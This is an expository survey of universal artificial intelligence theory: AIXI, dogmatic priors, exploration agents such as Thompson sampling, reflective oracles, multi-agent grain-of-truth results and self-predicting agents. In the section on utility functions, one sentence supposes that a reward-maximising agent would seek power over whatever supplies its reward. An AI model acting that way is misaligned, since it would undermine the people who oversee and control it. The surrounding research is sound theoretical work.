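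The main theorem states that, for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that is true of the source. The source can be arbitrarily complex. It can even depend on the forecasts, as the hostile sequences that defeat M do, provided that it still satisfies the model. In the example with pairs, an opponent could choose the first bit of every pair to make the forecasts of it wrong, and the forecaster would still learn to predict the second.

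The forecaster sets prices for a market of gamblers so that together they make no net profit. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who profit if the model is true and the forecast violates it. No gambler can gain without limit, so the forecast must approach every true model. Unlike the original theory of logical induction, this version allows random observations.

Kosoy proves that the forecaster exists but gives no rate of convergence and doesn't analyse how much computation the forecaster would need. The convergence is also weaker than M's on computable sources, where M's beliefs about the entire future converge. Kosoy's forecaster becomes confident that the bits will match in the next pair, or in the pair a thousand places ahead, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it becomes confident they will match in every future pair.

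## AIXI and the gap between good prediction and good action

Solomonoff's error bound assumes that the predictor's choices don't affect the data. An agent's actions do affect its data, including which data it never sees. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, combines Solomonoff induction with planning. It uses a universal mixture to predict the results of every possible course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate, but this doesn't guarantee that it behaves well.

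### Maximising and averaging

At each step, the agent takes an action a and then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Both the set of actions and the set of percepts are finite. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

of receiving the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar separates the percepts, which ν predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. No percept may depend on a later action.

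AIXI's beliefs are a universal mixture over environments that respond to actions:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where ν ranges over all lower semicomputable environments of this kind, including those that sometimes stop producing percepts. For an agent that lives for m steps, the first action is the a₁ that achieves the maximum in

max_{a₁} Σ_{e₁} max_{a₂} Σ_{e₂} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

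The term in brackets is the total reward in one possible future, and ξ gives that future's probability. Each sum averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each maximum picks the best action given everything seen so far. The same formula applies to later actions, with ξ conditioned on the history. An agent with an unlimited lifetime multiplies the reward at each step t by a discount γₜ, and the discounts have a finite sum.

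Suppose an agent lives for two steps and has two levers. The old lever always pays 0.5. The new lever always pays 1 in environment A, which has a weight of 0.4, and always pays 0 in environment B, which has a weight of 0.6. (The real mixture has infinitely many environments, but the calculation is the same.)

| First lever and its reward | Probability | Best second lever | Total reward | Probability × total |
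|---|---|---|---|---|
| new, pays 1 | 0.4 | new | 2 | 0.8 |
| new, pays 0 | 0.6 | old | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| old, pays 0.5 | 1 | old | 1 | 1.0 |

Starting with the new lever is worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and starting with the old one is worth 1.0. The agent therefore tries the new lever, even though its expected reward on the first step is only 0.4.

Trying the new lever first is worthwhile only because the second maximum comes after the first percept, so the agent can use what it has learned to choose its second action. If it had to commit to both actions in advance, its best plan would be to pull the old lever twice, for a total of 1.0. Pulling the new lever and then the old one would be worth 0.9, and pulling the new one twice would be worth 0.8.

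### What carries over from prediction

If the true environment μ is computable, the mixture dominates it for any sequence of actions, so the reasoning behind Solomonoff's error bound applies to the percepts the agent actually receives. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the future reward from its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1, which is called on-policy convergence.

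Solomonoff's bound limits the total error of forecasts along the history that occurs, so it doesn't extend to forecasts about actions the agent never takes. A commuter who takes the same train every day may learn to predict its delays very well without learning anything about the bus.

There is also no bound on lost reward like the one on prediction errors. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, one of the founding texts on AIXI, states that the complexity of the environment alone gives no useful bound. For example, in one environment, going left on the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, while in another the directions are reversed. Both have very short programs, but any agent that always makes the same first move gets nothing in one of them. It will quickly learn to predict the zeros, but this doesn't recover the lost reward. Unlike a sequence predictor's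 wrong guess, which counts as only one error, an agent's wrong action can forfeit all later reward.

### A prior that rules out experiments

AIXI can fail even when it could correct its mistake at any time. Suppose an agent pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, while a second lever would give 1 per step. The agent assigns 95% prior probability to an environment that matches the real one as long as the agent keeps to the first lever, but gives no reward ever again after a switch. It assigns the remaining 5% to the real environment. The expected reward per step is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for switching and 0.1 for staying, so the agent stays.

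No amount of experience corrects this, because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.1 from the first lever, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 95% and 5%. After a billion steps, every forecast the agent has made is correct, but it has received only a tenth of the reward it could have.

Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every computable policy π has a prior like this, which they call a dogmatic prior. They start from any universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that copies ξ until the agent departs from π, then gives reward 0 forever. Because ν is lower semicomputable, mixing ν and ξ in the proportion 1 to ε gives another universal mixture. Under the new mixture, departing from π has value at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than ε reward from doing so. Setting ε to 1/19 gives the 95% and 5% in the example.

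The prior doesn't require a very strange universal machine, since one that produces these weights needs only about five extra bits to run programs written for the original. For a predictor of a deterministic sequence, those bits add at most five wrong guesses. The same change of machine makes the agent with the levers lose 90% of its possible reward forever, so the invariance theorem for K has no counterpart for AIXI.

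Leike and Hutter suggest treating such machines as unnatural. One could require that a machine and some reference machine have short interpreters for each other, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. A five-bit interpreter would also count as short under most definitions. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the original machine, the policy and ε, but it can also be short if the policy is as simple as "always pull the first lever".

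Their other examples show how badly AIXI can do at easy tasks. In one, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. If it maximises only the next reward, however, the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices, and it succeeds at sequence prediction.

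A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for its whole life. The machine reads m random bits from the start of its program and uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the agent's two possible actions. Since every pattern of swaps is equally likely, the actions have no effect on the expected rewards in the first m steps. If the agent lives for exactly m steps, every policy is optimal under this prior.

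*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, says that AIXI implicitly solves the problem of when to explore, because actions that reduce its uncertainty can raise its expected reward. The agent in the two-step example tried the new lever for this reason. But expected reward depends on the agent's prior, and an agent with a dogmatic prior expects exploring to reduce its reward at every step. The problem isn't limited to artificial priors, since Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in all computable environments.

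### Every policy is Pareto optimal

An early argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved this in 2002, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* contains the corresponding result for the universal mixture as a predictor.

Leike and Hutter show that Pareto optimality is worthless as a standard for agents, because every policy, even "do nothing", is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, there must be a history at which the two first choose different actions and from which the rival does better. Another environment in the class reproduces this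 history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so π is still Pareto optimal.

The environment in this argument is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. Excluding complicated environments doesn't help much, because the argument still works if the class contains only environments with finitely many internal states.

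### Measuring intelligence with a universal mixture

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to define an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This sum is the expected reward of π under the universal mixture. AIXI maximises that quantity by definition, so it has the highest possible score. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, since the mixture includes an environment that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0, whatever the agent does.

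*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents this as an objective measure of intelligence. In 2015, Leike and Hutter concluded that it is subjective, because the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the measure and the agent use the same machine.

If AIXI is scored with a different mixture from the one it plans with, its score can be almost anything. For example, the scoring mixture could put 99.9% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action would score at least 0.999. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", a suitable dogmatic prior brings the score within any chosen distance of the maximum.

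An agent can also score well on the measure by memorising. With discounting, the distant future contributes very little to the score, so a lookup table of AIXI's first k actions scores almost as well as AIXI if k is large enough. Such a table is a finite program, although nobody could compute its entries.

The measure is still meaningful once someone has chosen a machine, because it then ranks policies by their average performance over a specific, very broad set of tasks. But the ranking is only as good as the reasons for choosing that machine, which is why *Bad Universal Priors* describes AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence.

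### Adding exploration

The natural fix is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. Ways of doing this can be compared by the agent's shortfall at step t, which is the difference between the best expected future reward available from its present situation and the expected future reward of its own policy. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment in a given class. There are several senses of asymptotic optimality, which differ in how many mistakes they allow.

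| Agent | When it explores | What happens to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When exploring looks profitable under its prior | Need not shrink |
| BayesExp | In phases that maximise the expected gain in information | Its average over time tends to 0 with probability 1 (weak optimality) |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws a hypothesis that recommends something new | Its expected value at step t tends to 0 (optimality in mean) |
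| Inq | With a probability that depends on the expected gain in information | It tends to 0 with probability 1 (strong optimality) |

BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, is weakly asymptotically optimal. This means it can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero. The result requires the agent's planning horizon to grow more slowly than time.

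Thompson sampling is much older. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Their agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
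2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the total discount. For example, if each reward counts 1% less than the one before and that share is 5%, the horizon is about 300 steps. The agent lets the share shrink towards zero over time.

In the lever example, each draw has a 5% chance of selecting the environment where the second lever pays 1, so the agent has about a 99.4% chance of switching within 100 draws. The first payment of 1 then refutes the hypothesis that switching leads to zero reward, and the agent stays with the better lever.

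Broadly, Thompson sampling works because the agent tests the hypotheses it draws. If the sampled environment overestimates the rewards available, following its best policy yields lower rewards than predicted, which is evidence against that hypothesis. If it underestimates them, the agent will see higher rewards than that hypothesis predicted whenever it draws a good one instead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the proof by dividing environments into accurate, overoptimistic and overpessimistic ones.

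Optimality in mean allows an agent to make infinitely many mistakes, provided their probability tends to zero. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a Thompson-sampling agent can take a safe action for a reward of 0.5 per step. For every k, the agent also considers the hypothesis that a detour starts leading to a reward of 1 after step k. No finite record rules out all of these hypotheses, so the agent keeps trying the detour. With a discount of 10% per step, it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 each time it is halfway along the detour. This happens less and less often but never stops, so Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal.

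No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but in 2016 nobody knew whether a randomised one could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that a randomised agent called Inq is, if it has a geometric discount or a similar one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, the probability of exploring tends to zero while the agent's beliefs about all sequences of actions become accurate. Occasional random actions aren't enough for this, because the environment may change over time.

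### The price of exploring

If the 95% hypothesis about the levers is true, switching ends all rewards. A Thompson sampler still has a 5% chance of switching at each draw, so with probability 1 it eventually switches and receives nothing from then on. AIXI with the same prior would keep receiving 0.1 a step forever.

The Thompson sampler is nevertheless asymptotically optimal in this case. After the switch, all actions are equally bad, so its shortfall is zero. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it without avoiding traps. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain something valuable. BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to lose a great deal of reward.

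Limiting the total reward an agent loses requires a further assumption. Regret is the best policy's expected reward over the first m steps minus the agent's. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discount meets some conditions, including that the horizon grows more slowly than time. Recoverable roughly means that an agent can act badly for a long time, switch to the best policy and still obtain nearly the best possible future reward. A maze can be recoverable if every corridor leads back to the start, but not if it has a pit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound how long the losses might last.

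Recoverability is a strong assumption if the agent's horizon stays fixed, as it does when each reward counts 1% less than the last, because recovery then has to get faster and faster as time passes. An ordinary maze wouldn't satisfy the assumption, since getting back from a far corner always takes the same number of steps. If the horizon grows, such mazes do satisfy it, because the agent has more and more time to recover.

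Exploration can be wasteful even where nothing is dangerous. Suppose there are 1,001 levers, where the first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward pulls the first lever and loses 0.01 a step compared with always pulling the best lever, or 10 over 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 other levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. It takes around 50,000 steps to overtake the first agent.

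One can reduce this loss by including the universal mixture itself among the hypotheses that Thompson sampling draws from. This is allowed because the mixture is a lower semicomputable environment, and its prior weight can be as close to 1 as one likes. The agent then behaves like AIXI nearly all the time, and its Legg–Hutter score can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's. But it still explores occasionally, so it will eventually try the lever it considers fatal.

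These results leave no good general standard for an agent in an unknown world where mistakes can be permanent. AIXI's caution depends entirely on whether its prior is right about the dangers, and the exploring agents ignore warnings that may be correct. Leike and colleagues would prefer guarantees that hold after a finite time, but think these are probably impossible without further assumptions about the environment.

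### How incomputable AIXI is

No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine it uses. Leike and Hutter prove this with a diagonal argument like Putnam's, applied to an agent instead of a predictor. They construct an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever once it does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be computable too and would have some positive weight w in the mixture. On-policy convergence implies that, in this environment, the reward AIXI expects from its own policy would approach 0. But the environment predicts every observation correctly, so its weight would never fall below w, and AIXI would always expect at least w from deviating. Once it expected less than w from its own policy, it would have to deviate, which is a contradiction.

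Even if a program can't compute AIXI's choices exactly, its guesses might converge to them. The main obstacle is ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can take either, but a program that estimates both values may forever switch which one it ranks higher. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem.

A second obstacle is that some environments stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 followed by an endless series of zeros. An agent using the original formula chooses the 0.01, because the reward of 1 isn't counted. Leike and Hutter use a different formula that counts every reward the agent receives before the environment ends.

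| Rewards that count (unlimited lifetime) | Exactly optimal agent | Agent within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards received before the environment ends | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Only rewards in histories that never end | Not limit-computable for some machines | Not limit-computable for some machines |

The approximately optimal agent in the first row is therefore on the same level as Solomonoff's forecasts, and again nobody can tell in general how long to run its program.

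### Death or ignorance

When a program in the mixture stops printing percepts, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one. The shortfall is called semimeasure loss. A sequence predictor can rescale its forecasts to sum to one, but an agent that plans ahead has to decide what value to assign to futures in which the percepts stop.

One reading of semimeasure loss is that the environment ends or the agent dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that the loss is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0 (cited in Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). Death is then the worst outcome if all other rewards are positive, but the best if they are all negative, in which case the agent becomes suicidal. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour,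 although it would make no difference if the environment never ended.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of dying. They suggest that it could represent ignorance instead, since a program that stops printing has stopped making predictions. The agent's belief would then be a set of probability distributions, containing every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. The Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even if the probabilities don't sum to one, gives this lowest value.

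If rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. They can differ if the lowest possible reward is above 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t).

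- **Death.** Always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better.
- **Ignorance.** Every possible reward is either 1 or 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at each remaining step. This adds another 2/3 to the value of action 2 and brings it to 4/3, so action 2 is now better.

The same beliefs and the same rewards thus lead to opposite choices, depending on what the missing probability means.

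The proposal also replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function, which assigns a value to the whole history of actions and percepts. This is partly for safety, since an agent that maximises a reward signal would arguably seek power over whatever provides the signal. The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that what happens very late makes very little difference, because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, for an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing.

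The worst-case values are lower semicomputable for non-negative utilities that a program can approximate from below. Under the death reading, values may not be lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative. This advantage of the worst-case reading is limited, because an approximately optimal AIXI needs only limit-computable values. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether there is a better way to redistribute the missing probability.

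### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, use AIXI to set an upper limit on machine intelligence. They rank systems on a scale inspired by the Legg–Hutter score. Artificial general intelligence, roughly at the level of a median human, ranks below artificial superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. AIXI is at the top, and because it is incomputable, real systems can only approach it.

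No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights, but AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. A more specialised learning algorithm, such as a large neural network, may do better on a particular set of tests. Because AIXI is a learning method, the fair comparison is with a network's architecture and training procedure, or with a trained network after AIXI has seen the same data.

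Leike and Hutter's results don't contradict this bound, but they limit what one can infer from it. Each universal machine has its own scale with its own AIXI at the top, and that agent can be near the bottom of another machine's scale. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. That would help the agent with the levers if the data included a record of someone else pulling the second lever, but more data from the lever it already pulls wouldn't help.

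They say they use the score only to formalise the idea of ever broader tests of ability, not as a literal measure. They also list the theory's shortcomings, including that AIXI is incomputable and so is not part of any environment it considers.

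## Agents that must predict themselves

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls AIXI dualistic because it is never part of the environments it considers. AIXI interacts with its world only through actions and percepts. The paper compares it to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head.

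A robot in the real world has none of these advantages. Its inputs and outputs have no sharp boundary, it is smaller than its world, and it is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it. It may also have to reason about itself, for example when it plans to improve its own program. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded.

One objection to AIXI is that it gets its results by being much larger than the world it has to learn about, which no embedded agent can be. The objection is not that nobody could run AIXI, since an idealised model can still explain something about practical systems.

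### When two AIXIs meet

Suppose two AIXI agents play a game against each other many times. Each agent's environment consists of the rules of the game and the other agent. But AIXI's mixture contains only lower semicomputable environments, and an environment that contains AIXI isn't lower semicomputable. Neither agent therefore has a grain of truth, meaning that its mixture doesn't include its true environment, and the proof that its predictions converge doesn't apply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that an AIXI that accepts slightly suboptimal actions is limit-computable but still not lower semicomputable, so this approximation doesn't solve the problem.

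The agents might still predict each other fairly well, since the universal mixture's total logarithmic loss is never much worse than that of any given computable predictor. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that even if this loss is small, without a grain of truth the weights of the hypotheses can swing back and forth forever, the probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages can be far off.

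Some small sets of policies avoid the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Suppose they play this game forever and each is certain that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until the first defection against them, and defect from then on. The step can be any number or infinity, and neither player knows the other's. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains that the best reply to such beliefs is always another policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. By Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, they then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Here they either both cooperate forever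 or both defect from some point on.

Adding the policy tit-for-tat breaks this arrangement. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected against it can restore cooperation by cooperating again, but no policy in the original set cooperates after defecting. The best reply may therefore lie outside the enlarged set.

The obvious way to predict another agent is to run its program. If two agents try this on each other, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither simulation finishes. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and change the route to prove it wrong.

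### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known is the halting oracle, which answers whether a given program ever stops. It works only for ordinary programs, because a program that could consult the oracle about itself could then do the opposite of the answer. Questions about programs that can consult a halting oracle need a stronger oracle. Each stronger oracle has the same limitation, so the hierarchy never ends.

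Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replaced this hierarchy in 2015 with a single reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that may themselves call it. Each question names a machine T that can toss coins, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability above p. In Leike and colleagues' version, where every output is 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

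- If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In all other cases, the oracle may answer yes, answer no, or choose between them at random with any fixed probability.

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.7 and no for every p above it. It may give either answer when p is exactly 0.7.

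The rules also cover machines that sometimes run forever. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never stops, the oracle can answer yes or no for any p from 0.5 to 0.8. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the answers switch from yes to no at a single point in this range. If that point is 0.6, the oracle in effect treats T as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. A program can find the point to any accuracy by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The oracle therefore turns every semimeasure of this kind into an ordinary probability measure, and an agent that uses it doesn't have to interpret missing probability as death or ignorance.

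The oracle's random answers prevent the liar paradox. Let L be a machine that asks the oracle whether L itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
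- If q is above 1/2, L outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, L outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow any answer.

The only consistent oracle answers this question by tossing a fair coin. A logical inductor handles paradoxical sentences about itself similarly, by moving their probabilities to the threshold.

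Other questions have several consistent answers. Suppose a machine asks the same question about itself but outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin, and each choice is consistent with how the machine then behaves. So there are many reflective oracles. The theory assumes that all the agents in a game use the same one, which settles in advance some of what they would otherwise have to coordinate on.

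### Why such an oracle exists

A short argument is enough for a single question. Suppose the machine in the question always halts after a limited number of steps and consults the oracle only about that question. Let f(q) be the probability that the machine outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes with probability q. Then f is continuous, because a small change in q changes this probability only slightly.

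The oracle can always answer no if f(0) is at most p, and always answer yes if f(1) is at least p. In the remaining case, f is above p at q = 0 and below it at q = 1, so it must equal p somewhere in between. At that value of q, the oracle can answer at random. For the machine L, f(q) is 1 − q, which equals 1/2 at q = 1/2.

A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many questions at once, and the answers depend on one another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a consistent set of answers exists, using a fixed-point argument that gives no method for finding it. Leike and colleagues then described a search that converges to a reflective oracle:

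1. List all possible questions in some order.
2. At stage k, write down approximate answers to the first k questions, as multiples of 2^(−k).
3. Run each machine in these questions for k steps with the approximate answers, and check whether the results already break a rule.
4. If they don't, go on to stage k + 1 with slightly more precise answers. If no extension works, go back and change an earlier choice.

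Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search returns to it only finitely often. The existence theorem guarantees that the search never runs out of options altogether. Some reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable.

A reflective oracle can't replace a halting oracle. Suppose we ask it about a machine that runs some program and outputs 1 if the program stops. If the program stops, the oracle must answer yes. But if the program runs forever, the oracle may also answer yes, so a yes doesn't show whether the program stops. Leike and colleagues show that no other question avoids this problem. If a machine could use the oracle to solve the halting problem, it could also calculate the oracle's answers instead of asking for them. It could then calculate the answer about its own output and always do the opposite, making that answer wrong.

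### A grain of truth about each other

Leike and colleagues expand AIXI's set of hypotheses to every environment that a machine with a particular reflective oracle can compute. The oracle fills in any missing probability. An agent that uses this set has a grain of truth about other agents like it.

The first is that the mixture of all these environments belongs to the set, so predicting with it doesn't require a more powerful machine. The second is that for every environment in the set, a machine with the same oracle can act optimally. Suppose the agent has two actions, a and b, whose expected future rewards V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

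(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If V(a) is 0.7 and V(b) is 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. Ties therefore don't cause the trouble here that they cause in approximating ordinary AIXI.

An environment that contains such agents is therefore in the set, and each agent gives it positive weight even though the agents are equally powerful. The agents are limit-computable because the oracle is.

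If the agents know the rules of a repeated game and are uncertain only about each other's policies, they eventually come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues prove this and note that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved it fully correctly. They find it surprising that the agents can reach equilibria in which the players act at random, since a Bayesian has no reason to randomise. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. If each player expects the other to show heads with probability 1/2, both choices are equally good, and the oracle can settle the tie at random.

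If the agents don't know the rules, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies, where the first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The first agent wins two rounds in three. It could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior that favours its current policy, so neither ever changes, even though both predict the course of the game correctly.

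Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap because they keep exploring. In any computable game, known or unknown, each agent's policy is within a given margin of the best reply to the others with a probability that tends to 1. The agents learn only about situations that arise, so their policies may be poor in others. They also won't necessarily learn to cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the outcome depends on the agents' priors and on chance.

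### A prior over universes

These agents have beliefs about their environment, including what other agents in it believe about them, but no beliefs about their own policy. AIXI doesn't need any, because it plans all its future actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, plans only one action ahead. It predicts its later actions with a mixture over policies, much as a chess player might judge a position by how well she usually does from there. As its actions improve, so do its predictions of them, and under further assumptions its behaviour approaches AIXI's. One of these assumptions, which Catt and colleagues did not prove, is that the mixture dominates Self-AIXI's actual policy. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent for which this assumption holds.

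Self-AIXI still has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues combine them. Their hypotheses are universes, where a universe λ gives probabilities for the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. The agent's beliefs are the mixture

ρ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = Σ w(λ) · λ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ).

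For any history h, this mixture gives the probability ρ(a | h) that the agent's next action will be a, and the probability ρ(e | ha) that the percept e will follow that action. The first serves as the agent's model of itself. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to ρ(e | ha), observes the percept, and updates the weights of the universes on both the action and the percept.

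AIXI never updates on its own actions, because its hypotheses take them as given. An agent with a prior over universes treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in. If most of the universes where it cooperates also contain another agent that cooperates, then cooperating raises the probability it assigns to the other agent cooperating.

The main theorem on prediction has the same form as for M. If the mixture dominates the true universe, then with probability 1 its forecasts of the entire future, including the agent's own actions, converge to the truth. Dominance is harder to achieve than usual because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior may change what it does, and therefore which universe is the true one.

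Predicting actions and percepts together isn't enough to satisfy the condition. Wyeth and Hutter's Joint AIXI, also from 2025, predicts both with ordinary Solomonoff induction, but the agent's behaviour isn't lower semicomputable and so falls outside its own set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. The first extends reflective oracles to universes. The second introduces the reflective universal inductor, a predictor for programs that may themselves call that predictor, and proves that it exists.

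### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

Agents can resemble each other because they share an origin, like two AI systems built on the same base model, or because they have found the same solution to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues argue that any agent with a simplicity prior will take such similarities into account, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description.

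Suppose an agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe, and its opponent's unrelated policy takes another 100. Leaving out the rest of the universe, the two together take 200 bits. If the opponent is a copy, a program can reuse the first policy, which might take only 10 more bits, for a total of 110. The simplicity prior therefore gives the universe with the copy 2^90 times as much weight as the universe with that particular unrelated opponent. With separate priors over policies and environments, the agent and its copy would still take 200 bits, because the shared policy would be described twice.

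The degree of structural similarity in a universe λ, with agent policy π and environment ν, is

log₂( w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ),

where w(π) and w(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. In the example it is about 90 bits. This is also the difference between the limits on total logarithmic loss, which are 110 bits for the joint prior and 200 bits for the separate ones. These are only upper limits, so the joint prior needn't predict better in every such universe, and it has a worse limit in universes where the agents are less similar than it expects. Meulemans and colleagues show that, averaged over universes according to the joint prior, its loss is never higher than that of the separate priors.

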